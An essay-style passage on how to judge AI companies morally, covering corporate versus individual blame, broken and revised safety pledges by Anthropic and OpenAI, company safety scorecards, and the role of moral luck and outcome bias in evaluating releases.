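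Each director has been consistent, and the trouble arises only when someone combines their votes. List and Pettit proved that when questions are logically connected like these, no procedure that treats all members alike and all questions alike can guarantee the group a complete and consistent set of answers. The board therefore has to give something up. It can answer the two questions and accept a release that most directors oppose, or it can vote only on the release and leave the company without agreed reasons.

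Suppose the board votes question by question and the model turns out to be unsafe. A critic who says that the directors thought the release was fine is wrong about two of them. Cole thought the model was dangerous, and Boyd, who misjudged the danger, thought the release was illegal. But the fact that they would have voted against the release doesn't by itself excuse them. They could see that the procedure was leading to a release, and either could have asked for a vote on the release itself or objected in writing.

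The example doesn't settle whether the company is to blame, because a sceptic can point out that somebody chose to vote question by question and that a person cast each vote.

### The case for blaming only people

Manuel Velasquez argued in 1983 that companies are not morally responsible for anything. In his view, blame for an act belongs to whoever formed the intention and carried it out with their own body. A company has no body apart from those of its members, so only its members can be to blame for what it does. David Rönnegard, in *The Fallacy of Corporate Moral Agency* (2015), also denies that companies have intentions of their own. A decision procedure can produce a result that nobody wanted, but sceptics deny that this shows the procedure or the company wanted it.

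Björnsson and Hess reply that a person's choices also depend on events inside her that aren't choices, such as processes in her brain. We still hold her responsible as long as her own commitments shape what happens. Comparing a company to a person is helpful but imperfect, because employees, unlike brain cells, can refuse to take part.

People who reject corporate blame can still hold several people responsible together. Mäkelä (2013), in *Collective Responsibility*, holds that only human beings are moral agents, but that they can be responsible jointly as well as separately. Cases in which the individual faults seem too small for the harm are harder for this view. Almost two hundred people died when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987. An inquiry found the operating company sloppy from top to bottom, but, as List recounts, nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that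 seemed to match the disaster. As Lütge and Mukerji describe the dilemma in *Responsibility, Order Ethics, and Group Agency*, it seems that we must either blame people for what they could not control or accept that in many cases nobody is responsible.

List warns against arguing that companies must be responsible just because the alternative, that nobody is to blame, is unwelcome. Sometimes a terrible thing happens and nobody did wrong. To blame the ferry company, we have to show that it could have known better and done better, as we would with a person.

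People who assess AI companies often don't need to settle this dispute. Suppose the leaders who cut short a developer's safety tests have retired, but the company still pays bonuses for early launches. List could still blame the company, while Velasquez would have to blame the present leaders for keeping the bonuses. On either view, the company should end them. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* argues that efforts to make companies responsible have failed because their supporters mistake companies for moral agents, and that these supporters might do better to pursue a political goal. Someone who rejects that explanation can still accept some of the advice, since a regulator can restrict a company without deciding whether it is a moral agent.

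### Whether a company can feel guilty

Blaming someone usually means calling on them to feel guilty, but a company seems unable to feel guilt. Björnsson and Hess respond by describing what guilt does. People who feel guilty believe they are responsible for something bad and keep their attention on it. They accept rebukes, compensate the people they harmed and try to change.

In their example, a rival accuses Acme of polluting a river, and a first investigation suggests that the rival is right. Acme's board adopts the position that Acme is responsible. The company reprimands the managers who designed the production line, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong, donates to environmental causes and begins an expensive cleanup. All this could happen without any employee feeling guilty, since the staff may privately think the accusation is false.

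Björnsson and Hess argue that Acme may compensate victims simply because its policy is to compensate people it has harmed, even at some cost, rather than to protect its image. Concern for its image may explain why it adopted the policy years ago, but people's sense of guilt may also have evolved because it was useful to them. Björnsson and Hess also say that the pain of guilt matters because it is disruptive and unwelcome, and that having to overhaul its own habits is disruptive and unwelcome for a company too.

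Their claim is only that if companies can have beliefs and aims, they can also have an equivalent of guilt. Readers who find corporate guilt absurd may conclude that companies don't have beliefs or aims either. *The Unemotional Corporation* stresses that even with this equivalent of guilt, a company cannot imagine how the people it has wronged feel, and concludes that we should stop thinking of companies as persons.

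Both views give an assessor reason to discount the tone of a company's apology. If a developer's model helped a criminal break into a hospital's records, she can check whether the developer paid the hospital before a court ordered it to, whether it changed its rules for releasing models, and whether it still follows the new rules a year later.

### Why companies draw anger but little sympathy

Psychologists have studied how people react to companies, though not how they ought to react. *Corporations are Cyborgs* (Rai and Diermeier, 2015) reports four experiments. The Association for Psychological Science's *Are Corporations People, Too?* describes one of them, in which participants read online about an entrepreneur or a company that had either stolen customers' information or been driven into bankruptcy by a crime. Participants then rated their anger at the thief or their sympathy for the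 victim on a five-point scale. They felt anger at the company when it was the thief, but less sympathy for it than for the entrepreneur when it was the victim.

Across the experiments, participants thought that companies could form intentions but could not feel pain, and their belief that companies could not feel pain helped explain their lack of sympathy. The gap disappeared when the participants were senior executives, and also when the researchers presented Google in human terms. Participants felt more sympathy and less anger toward a sports team, which they saw as more able to feel and less able to plan than companies.

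Another experiment suggests that people may be suspicious of companies from the start. Plitt, Savjani and Eagleman scanned the brains of 42 people as they read about good, bad and neutral acts. Brain activity was much the same whether the actor was a person or a company, but bad acts by companies provoked stronger negative emotions. When a company did something neutral, such as buying a printer, brain activity resembled the response to wrongdoing. The study was small, and brain scans can't show whether companies are agents.

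*The Morality of Organization vs. Organized Members* reports that people see an "organization" as having more control over bad outcomes, and more responsibility for them, than its "members". So readers may react differently to "OpenAI ignored the warning" and "the people who run OpenAI ignored the warning", even if both sentences describe the same meeting. A critic can guard against this by trying to name the people who made the decision.

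She should also be careful about whom she names. *The scientific explanation for why we get so mad at corporations*, written by psychologists for Quartz, says that fines leave the public unsatisfied because a company can't suffer, which helps to explain the pressure to make senior people suffer instead. AI companies have unusually famous leaders, such as Altman, Amodei and Musk, but the fact that one of them could suffer for a decision isn't evidence that he made it.

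### The problem of many hands

In a 1980 article about government, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to judge each official by what that person contributed, knew and could have done. He thought that blaming only whoever is at the top ignores what subordinates did, and that blaming everyone involved treats people alike who did very different things.

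Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in the 1990s. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, some of them fatal. Its software had errors, but the manufacturer had also removed hardware safeguards found in earlier machines and tested the new one poorly. Nissenbaum thought that computing made it especially hard to hold anyone responsible, partly because engineers regard bugs as inevitable and people blame the computer. AI developers have the same problem on a larger scale. One team chooses the training data, another trains the model, others test and sell it, and customers use it in ways that none of the teams planned.

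The work can still be divided among those who set a policy, those who carry it out and those who could object. In the invented company that stopped its safety tests after three of eight planned weeks, the chief executive set the policy when she moved the launch forward. An engineer carried it out by releasing the model to customers. The head of testing, who could have delayed the launch, knew that five weeks of tests were missing and said nothing.

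Leaders also set policy indirectly. If a chief executive gives her staff three weeks for eight weeks' work and never asks how they managed it, she can't claim afterwards that she didn't know they were cutting corners. How much blame people deserve for failing to object depends largely on their jobs. The head of testing is more at fault for keeping quiet than a salesman who knew as much, because the company employs her to speak up.

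Blaming one person for a wrong doesn't necessarily leave less blame for others. Björnsson and Hess observe that if one person hires another to do something wrong, we often hold both responsible. The chief executive's guilt therefore doesn't excuse the head of testing, and a company can be at fault along with its managers.

### Employees

AI safety researchers have argued on online forums about whether to criticise people for working at the largest developers. Some say critics should leave safety staff alone. This view has some merit, because safety staff test models and try to make them less dangerous, it is hard to know whether they could do more good elsewhere, and criticism may drive out the most conscientious among them. The counterargument is that institutions depend on individual judgement to keep them in check, and employees are less likely to notice that the company is going wrong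 and refuse to help if everyone has agreed that their choice of employer is beyond criticism.

The reply is the stronger argument, because a general exemption would protect not only a researcher who delays a dangerous launch but also one whose tests do little except give the company something reassuring to publish. Critics can allow for how hard the choice was and still ask what a particular person does in the job.

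People also disagree about the character of AI company employees. In one forum exchange, an Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable argued that most people at AI companies range from morally unremarkable to deeply principled. The employee thought it takes less of a moral failing to accept such a job than to work for a tobacco company, although AI could do far more harm. A critic answered that tobacco kills about eight million people a year while superintelligent AI could kill eight billion, and that AI staff have heard the warnings from their own chief executives. The employee replied that it makes no sense to judge people by a calculation based on beliefs they don't share.

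The employee is right that the size of a harm is a poor measure of character. An ordinary driver can kill a family by glancing at his phone. But he is still to blame for glancing at it, and ordinary people can also be negligent in their choice of work. The employee conceded that one could reasonably accuse many people at AI companies of negligence or wilful ignorance. That is a serious charge, but it falls far short of calling them evil or demanding that society stigmatise the whole profession.

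Sincere belief is only a partial defence. Someone who thinks the danger is tiny shows less disregard for others than someone who thinks it is large and carries on, but may still be at fault for never examining the evidence. The Anthropic employee thought there was around a 25% chance that the work was a horrible mistake. Like Anthropic itself, the employee therefore cannot plead ignorance. The employee argued instead that the work makes catastrophe less likely overall.

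People can also owe something for harm they could not have foreseen. Another participant gave the example of someone who works hard for a company that turns out to be cheating its customers. She should help put things right, even if nobody could fairly blame her for joining.

### Allotting blame

An assessor can assign blame for a particular decision by asking what authority each person involved had, what she knew or should have found out, whether she could have refused, and what she would have lost by refusing.

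In the case of the shortened tests, the chief executive deserves the most blame. She had the authority to keep to the original date, she knew what was missing, and the company would have lost a contract if she had refused to hurry. The head of testing also knew, and had the power to delay the launch. If she risked losing her job by using that power, that reduces her blame only somewhat, because taking such risks is part of the job she accepted. A junior engineer whose visa depends on his job, and who could not have stopped the launch, deserves little blame for it. He would deserve more if he wrote the announcement that the model had "passed our safety tests", because he could have declined to write something false. A contractor who labelled some of the training data and never heard about the tests deserves no blame.

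The answers affect one another. Authority counts for little if someone had no way of knowing that anything was wrong, and a personal loss that would excuse going along with a small risk may not excuse a large one. Losing a bonus, for example, is a poor excuse when strangers' lives are at stake. A well-known researcher with savings and offers from three other companies can refuse far more easily than the junior engineer can, so her lack of formal authority excuses her less. She could also refuse without resigning, for example by declining to sign a safety report or sending her objections to the board.

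Formal authority can also be a misleading guide to who has power. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, then agreed within days to take him back after nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave. Few of those employees could have changed the board's mind alone, so an assessor should ask what staff could have done together, while remembering that it is hard for any one of them to organise the rest.

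The same questions apply to the company. Suppose one team at a developer learns that its model can break into a certain kind of database, and another team knows that most hospitals keep their records in that kind of database. Neither team tells the other, and the developer releases the model. No individual knew enough to see the danger, but the company held both facts and could easily have brought them together. Under List's conditions, a critic could blame the company for this. Someone who agrees with Velasquez would ask who was in charge of making sure the two teams talked.

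## Comparing what developers do with what they promised

Once an assessor knows who made a decision, she can compare it with what the company told people it would do and with what it owed them even if it had said nothing. She usually doesn't need to know the company's motives first, because the people it let down have the same complaint whatever its motives were.

### Duties that do not depend on a promise

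A company has some duties whether or not it has mentioned them. Philosophers disagree about where these duties come from. A follower of Mill would say we have them because people can't plan their lives if they can't trust one another, while Ross thought that keeping promises and making amends were duties that needed no further justification. But philosophers agree about most ordinary cases, so an assessor can usually apply the duties without choosing a theory.

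Five duties cover most complaints about AI companies. A company should be honest, which rules out both false statements and true ones chosen to mislead. It should keep its commitments. It should warn people about dangers its work poses to them that they could not discover for themselves, though it may withhold details that would help an attacker. It should obey the law, except perhaps where a law is seriously unjust. When it harms someone, it should fix the fault and compensate the victim as far as it can.

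These duties keep a comparison between companies fair, because a company that promises nothing has no promises to break. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, expert reviewers described the danger thresholds in xAI's safety framework as “effectively non-binding”, because no procedure connects crossing a threshold to a decision about release. xAI still owes the public honesty and care. If only broken promises counted, it might rank above a company that had promised much more and kept most of it.

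### Four kinds of stated value

Some of developers' statements about their values commit them to more than others. When a company makes a *promise*, it tells people that it will do a specific thing and invites them to count on it. If it fails to do so without a good excuse, it has wronged them. Even if it has a good excuse, such as that keeping the promise would have led to deaths, it still owes them an explanation and whatever it can do to make up for the failure.

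A *revisable policy* is a rule that the company follows for now and says it may change. The company can change the rule without failing anyone, but it shouldn't ignore the rule while it is in force, because people reasonably assume that a company follows its current rules. Anthropic (2026) lists some small failures of this kind in the public history of its safety policy. In 2024, for example, it admitted finishing a round of tests three days late and leaving some basic techniques out of other tests. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. That was a legitimate revision, though it also made the rule easier to keep.

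An *aspiration* is a goal the company hopes to reach. OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) benefits all of humanity is an aspiration, and so are the targets in the safety roadmap that Anthropic now publishes. Missing an aspiration isn't wrong, since anyone with ambitious goals will miss some. But if the company never seriously tries, it is misleading people about what it cares about. To judge whether it tried, an assessor can look at how much money, staff and time it put into the goal.

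*Advertising* is language meant to make people think well of the company. “We care deeply about safety” is too vague for anyone to show that the company failed to live up to it. An assessor should treat any lies in advertising like other lies and give the company no credit for the rest.

Companies often use the word "commitment" for all four, so she has to sort a statement by what a reasonable listener would have taken it to mean. A company can also benefit from leaving this unclear, because it can present a rule as a promise when it wants praise and as a revisable policy when someone asks why the rule is gone.

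### When a change of policy is a breach

Suppose Birch, the invented company that sells a model to hospitals, has published a rule that it will not launch anything until an outside laboratory has checked it. The laboratory goes bankrupt. Birch revises the rule honestly if it announces that it will drop the rule in three months, explains why, and offers to release any hospital from its contract. Suppose instead that the laboratory is open but slow, and Birch deletes the rule the night before a launch, after the hospitals have paid. Birch has then broken its word, even if the fine print allowed it to change its policies at any time.

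The two cases differ in how much notice Birch gave, what reasons it had, who had relied on the rule, and who gained from the change. Notice lets people protect themselves or object. A good reason is usually something the company has learned since it made the rule. A difficulty the company already knew about when it made a promise is a poor excuse for dropping that promise. Reliance matters because people who trusted the company's word may have given something up, such as the chance to buy from someone else. A right to revise the rule protects the company only to the extent that those people knew about that right.

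When a change benefits the company, an assessor has reason to look more closely at the notice the company gave and its explanation. The benefit doesn't necessarily make the change dishonest, since sensible changes often save money.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's best-known commitment was to stop building stronger models if it could not make them safe enough. Anthropic (2023) set this out in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into safety levels and listed the safeguards for each. The company would test a model every three months and each time the effective computing power used to train it grew fourfold. If a model was close to the next level and that level's safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training until they were. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

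Anthropic did reserve the right to change the policy, with its board's approval and after consulting the trust that protects its mission. It expected most changes to be small, but could imagine “a substantial loosening” in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. But in a footnote about measuring risk, it wrote that the danger from other companies' models “does not mean it is acceptable for ours to” be dangerous too. In 2024 it added a wider exception, under which it might lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same danger point without equivalent ones. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still called the policy “a public commitment not to train or deploy” potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

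Version 3.0 replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says that the company “cannot commit to following” the recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its competitors at the frontier can make such a case, it will wait until it matches them. It no longer promises to pause when it is level with a careless rival, which is when a pause would hurt its competitive position most.

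The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and in some cases an outside expert must review it. If the company goes ahead largely because rivals' models pose similar dangers, its board and the trust must both approve the report. In April Anthropic added a statement that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Any company is free to do that, so the statement gives the public nothing to rely on.

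Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests had proved ambiguous. For example, its models now pass most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but it can't show that the risk is high either. Second, governments had been slower to act than it had hoped. Third, a company might be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards alone, such as protection against theft by the most capable state hackers. In the policy, Anthropic adds that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

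The critics' main complaint is that Anthropic had promised otherwise. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute thought the retreat had “undermined safety frameworks across the board”. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change by someone who works on the policy, answers that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the writer, who was not speaking for the company, accepts that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

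The company published the old text, the new text and its reasons, so anyone could see what had changed. But the new policy took effect the day it was announced, so people who had relied on the pledge had no time to object beforehand.

Some of Anthropic's reasons are better than others. It learned by running the tests that they were ambiguous, which is a good reason to rewrite the testing rules. The difficulty of building the strongest safeguards alone is a weaker reason, because Anthropic says it recognised this when it wrote the first policy, and that policy required the company to pause if it could not build a safeguard. Competition is also a weaker reason, because Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023, and a promise to pause whatever rivals do is worth having mainly because some of them may not pause.

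Many people seem to have relied on the pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the commitment to pause as perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that outsiders should hold it to account. Some people may have taken jobs at Anthropic, or argued against stricter laws, partly because they believed the policy was binding.

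Anthropic gains from the change because it can now keep up with a careless rival without breaking its own rules. If the company is right that pausing alone would make the world less safe, the public gains too. But in that case, the company should not have made the promise, and people who relied on it could still complain.

Anthropic is probably best described as having openly withdrawn a promise it had encouraged people to treat as firm. It deserves credit for being open and for acting before the pledge required a pause, since it could have kept the wording and quietly defined the higher safety levels so that it would always pass. The withdrawal shows that outsiders can rely only so far on a promise the company can revise by itself, so they should give less weight to its remaining promises to delay. It doesn't show that Anthropic has released a model without adequate safeguards.

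Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the Future of Life Institute's finding that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped commitments to pause. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, lets it adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. An assessor who calls Anthropic's change a betrayal should check whether she has said the same about the others, allowing for how firmly each had promised.

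### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

OpenAI made a commitment of similar weight in July 2023. It set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and said that over four years it would give this problem 20% of the computing power it had already secured. The chips that train AI models are expensive and every team wants them, so this was a lot to offer.

In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company broke up the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been “struggling for compute”. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never come close to receiving 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. Altman had already responded to Leike's departure by saying Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do and that it was committed to doing it,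 but this did not settle how much computing power the team had received.

If the reports are accurate, OpenAI was failing to keep a promise, since it had named an amount, a purpose and a period. It could say in its defence that less than one of the four years had passed, and that other teams could carry on the work. It had also never said how much it would provide each year. But it had broken up the team it created for this work, so it owed the public some explanation of where the computing power would go instead. It owed this even more to researchers who had joined the team because of the pledge.

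OpenAI did worse than Anthropic at giving notice and reasons. Anthropic published its change and argued for it, while outsiders learned of OpenAI's alleged shortfall from departing staff and the press. But Anthropic's change may matter more to the public, because a shortage of computing power slows safety research, while Anthropic gave up a promise not to train models it could not make safe.

### Scoring the companies

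Critics can pick the individual cases that suit them, so some researchers score every company on the same list of questions. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, studied eight commitments that sixteen companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders test its models or offers rewards for reporting flaws. Two of the researchers independently scored each company, using only documents the companies had published by the end of 2024, and the whole team settled disagreements.

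The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple, which had signed at least ten months after the others, scored lowest, with 13%. Most companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model.

For the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies on how responsibly they develop and deploy AI, regardless of what the companies had promised. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from public sources and from a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert graded the areas they knew about. The institute averaged the grades for each area, then averaged those results to get an overall grade for each company.

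| | Score on White House commitments | Overall safety grade | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ (2.66) | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C (2.28) | D+ | B- |
| Google | 77% | C (2.01) | D | B- |
| Meta | 67% | D+ (1.32) | F | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | F (0.65) | F | D |

The first column comes from Wang and colleagues and the rest from the Future of Life Institute, which grades Google's AI division, Google DeepMind. (“Existential safety” means preparation for keeping control of AI systems as capable as people or more so.)

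The most serious objection to both scorecards is that they reward disclosure. A company that protects its models very well but says nothing about it will score worse than one that publishes a description of mediocre protection. Wang and colleagues accept this, and say that a zero means only that they found no adequate public evidence. They point out that companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, but that most could disclose more without weakening their security. The Future of Life Institute also admits that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume that official reports are truthful.

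Candour can also expose a company to criticism that its rivals avoid. OpenAI disclosed in its survey answers that outsiders had finished testing its model only after staff had used it widely for some time. The reviewers rightly saw this as a weakness. But no other company explained how its outside tests related to internal use, so the others may be doing the same thing or worse.

A yes-or-no indicator can miss most of what matters about a promise. OpenAI did advance AI safety research and got the mark for it, but it would have got the same mark whether its safety team received 20% of the computing power or 2%. Meta got the mark for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. Companies that make no audio or visual models got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and pictures.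 Wang and colleagues blame some of this on the commitments, since a company that has only promised to work on “protecting children” can keep that promise in almost any way it likes. Under the earlier classification, such a promise is closer to advertising.

The scores also depend on judgement. The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of the marks and disagreed on the rest about whether there was enough evidence. A single company can also change an average substantially. Wang and colleagues give the average score for protecting model weights as 17% in one place and 23% in another, which is exactly the difference between scoring the software company Palantir at zero and at full marks.

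An assessor also has to decide how much each item counts. If every indicator counts equally, labelling AI-generated pictures, which has four indicators, counts more than protecting model weights, which has three. The Future of Life Institute lets each reviewer decide how to weigh the indicators within an area, but it counts the six areas equally. Anthropic leads OpenAI mainly because of its grades for governance, information sharing and current harms, and the two would be level if only existential safety counted. The institute also gives credit to companies that answer its own survey or endorse a call to prohibit superintelligence. An assessor who doubts that a ban is wise could reasonably leave out the endorsement.

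These objections make the exact rankings doubtful, but some results would stay the same under almost any weighting. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google score higher than Meta in all six of the institute's areas, and none of the nine companies gets more than a D+ for existential safety. The scorecards are most useful when an assessor looks up the marks relevant to her question and reads the evidence behind them.

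### Judging Amodei by his conduct

Critics also compare what executives say with what they do. In *There are no heroes in commercial AI*, published in March 2026, the cognitive scientist Marcus argues that Amodei is not very different from Altman. He accuses both of hyping their products, training them on other people's work without permission, warning of disaster to raise money, and predicting artificial general intelligence within a few years and then quietly moving the date. He also says Anthropic “reneged on its own core safety pledge”.

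The charge about the pledge is the strongest of these, for the reasons already given, and Anthropic answers it with its argument for the rewrite. The predictions are weaker evidence because a forecast is not a promise, and a wrong forecast is dishonest only if the person who made it didn't believe it. Marcus also wrote a little early, since one prediction he cites, from August 2023, gave a range of two to three years and still had five months left.

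Marcus gives Amodei credit for standing up to the US defence department over mass surveillance and over weapons that choose targets without human control. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic lost a contract by refusing to allow unrestricted military use of its model. But Marcus thinks Anthropic's limits do too little. He argues that soldiers who have to approve dozens of targets an hour can't check the AI's suggestions properly, so keeping a human in charge may not prevent terrible mistakes. He thinks Claude probably helped select an Iranian school that American forces bombed, though nobody has established that it did.

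When journalists asked Amodei about such a strike, which reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the system. He added that this use “doesn't even violate our red lines”, because a person had made the final decision. If so, Anthropic kept to its stated values. But it chose those limits itself, and staying within them doesn't show that it took enough care. An assessor would also want to know what Anthropic had told the military about the model's errors, and whether it later tried to find out what had happened.

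In November 2026 the journalist Garrison Lovely responded in Obsolete to Amodei, who had just denied wanting people to surrender their free will to AI and said he had always argued for “AI to be governed by legitimate democratic processes”. Lovely wrote that a legitimate process would begin by asking the public whether anyone should build such a technology, and that Amodei had already made that decision for everyone. He also objected to the timing, because Amodei had told CBS that some form of joint oversight by democratic governments would be “the work of years” but thought that extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as the following year.

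Amodei's statement about democracy is an aspiration, not a promise to hold a vote before building anything, so Lovely has not caught him breaking his word. The fair test is whether he is seriously trying to achieve what he described. In his defence, democracies usually govern new technologies by passing laws, and nobody expects a company to win a referendum before it develops a product. But this defence is weaker when the company's leader thinks the product might threaten human survival. If Amodei is right about the danger and the timing, oversight that takes years to set up could come too late to affect the most important decisions.

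Lovely says that the public would never vote for the technology if it had the chance, but he gives no polling or other support for this. His point about the order of events doesn't depend on that claim, because people can complain that nobody asked them even if they would have said yes. He sent Amodei five questions, including whether any country's public would choose to let AI systems improve themselves. Lovely published the questions the same day, when Amodei had not yet answered, which is too soon to hold the lack of a reply against Amodei.

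## Judging by results and by the risks taken

The simplest reason to judge developers by results is that a developer can keep every promise it has made and still do great harm, and its victims will care more about the harm than about the promises. Results are also easier to observe than motives and harder to fake than a safety policy. Holding a company responsible for results also gives it a reason to find out whether its precautions work. If it has to answer only for its procedures, it has a reason to follow them even when they don't work.

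The main difficulty with judging by results is luck. Suppose two fictional developers, Cedar and Elm, each skip the same five weeks of tests and release models with the same flaw. A criminal happens to try Cedar's model first and uses it to shut down a hospital's records, and three patients die. Elm reads the news and fixes its model before anyone misuses it. If only results count, Cedar did something terrible and Elm did nothing wrong, although they were equally careless.

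### Moral luck

Philosophers speak of moral luck when people judge someone partly for something they could not control. The term comes from Bernard Williams, and Thomas Nagel's best-known article on the subject began as a reply to him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*. Nagel's *Moral Luck* (1979) starts from Kant's claim that a good will which achieved nothing would still “sparkle like a jewel in its own right”. Kant would presumably also have judged a bad will without regard to its results, so he would give Cedar and Elm the same verdict.

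Nagel observes that most of us don't judge this way. In one of his examples, included in an MIT OpenCourseWare ethics handout, a truck driver has not had his brakes checked. He is negligent either way, but we judge him more harshly if a child runs into the road, the brakes fail and he kills the child. Nagel thinks this is more than a passing emotional reaction, because we can say beforehand how the verdict will depend on the result. Someone who leaves a baby in the bath with the water running knows that she will have done something awful if the baby drowns, and will merely have been careless if it doesn't. Yet we also believe that nobody is to blame for what they can't control. Nagel thinks both beliefs are deeply held, and he does not claim to reconcile them.

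Williams's main example is a painter loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in Tahiti. The painter can't know whether he will produce great work. Williams argues that only success could justify the choice in the painter's own eyes, and that even if he succeeds, his family might still have a valid complaint. An AI executive who expects her company's future cures to justify the risks it takes today is in a similar position, except that the people she puts at risk are mostly strangers.

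Enoch and Marmor (2007), in *The case against moral luck*, accept that a fatal accident seems to make reckless driving morally worse, but they reject moral luck. Two other facts can explain much of why it seems worse. First, Cedar owes the hospital and the patients' families compensation and Elm doesn't, but owing more is different from being more to blame. Second, an accident is often our only evidence that someone was careless. In the example we already know that both companies were equally careless, so the deaths aren't further evidence of carelessness. It seems fairest to blame them equally and to expect Cedar to do much more to make amends.

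### How results distort judgement

Even people who agree with this in principle find it hard to apply. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have an operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. Students read the case once with a successful operation and once with a fatal one, with other cases in between. They rated the decision higher when the man lived, although the risk was the same.

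Across all matched pairs of cases, the average difference was 0.70 points. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to affect the ratings. Seven said no, but they too had rated successful decisions higher.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The difference was larger, perhaps because nobody could remember and repeat an earlier answer.

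| Study | Who chose the operation | Average rating if it succeeded | Average rating if it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey | Physician | 0.85 | -0.05 |
| Baron and Hershey | Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

Participants might have suspected that the physician knew something the description left out. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment with bets on a fair roulette wheel, where there was nothing more to know. Forty participants used a scale from 30 to -30 to rate a man's decision to take an 80% chance of $300 instead of a certain $200. The average rating was 7.5 if he won and -6.5 if he lost. They also thought better of him for taking the $200 if they learned that the gamble would have failed.

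Outcomes also influence trust. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, 111 students said whether they would let a classmate choose a deck of cards for both of them, where each would win $20 if the card drawn was red. In one version, the classmate first drew from a deck with an unknown mix of colours, then switched to an ordinary deck. If both draws won, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose again and one became less willing. If both lost, three became more willing and 12 less. But the losing classmate had reasoned better, since drawing a black card is a reason to abandon an unknown deck and drawing a red one is a reason to stay with it.

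Calling this a bias assumes that outcomes should not count, and most of the people in the replication disagreed. Only 44 said people should ignore the outcome when rating the decision, and even they rated successful decisions higher. Counting the outcome is hard to defend when the description already gives the odds, because the man's death can't change whether an 8% risk was worth taking. It makes more sense in ordinary life. Baron and Hershey point out that when outsiders don't know what a decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence that the danger was visible, especially if the decision-maker has a reason to deceive them.

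Outsiders are often in that position with AI developers, so a disaster is a good reason to open an inquiry. Once investigators have the company's test results and messages, they should judge the decision by those. Inquiries rarely follow good results, though, so a developer like Elm may never have to explain itself.

### Which results matter for which verdict

"Results" can mean three things. The *actual* results are what happened. The *foreseeable* results are those a competent developer could have predicted, along with their likelihoods, from the evidence it had or should have gathered. The results the developer *expected* are what its own people thought would happen, sensibly or not.

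Whether a release was permissible depends on the foreseeable results. The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a doctor with three drugs for a painful skin complaint. The first would relieve it. Of the other two, one would cure the patient completely and one would kill him, but the doctor can't tell which is which. She should clearly give the first drug, although she knows that one of the others would have a better result. A rule telling her to do whatever would turn out best wouldn't help her choose, and it wouldn't help a board decide whether to release a model. But skipping tests doesn't excuse a developer, because the foreseeable results include what those tests would have shown.

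Blame depends more on what the developer expected. If its leaders thought a release would probably kill people and went ahead, they showed contempt for those people even if their fears were baseless. If they honestly expected no harm, how they reached that belief matters. Leaders who ignored a warning because it was inconvenient are much more to blame than leaders who investigated it and made a mistake.

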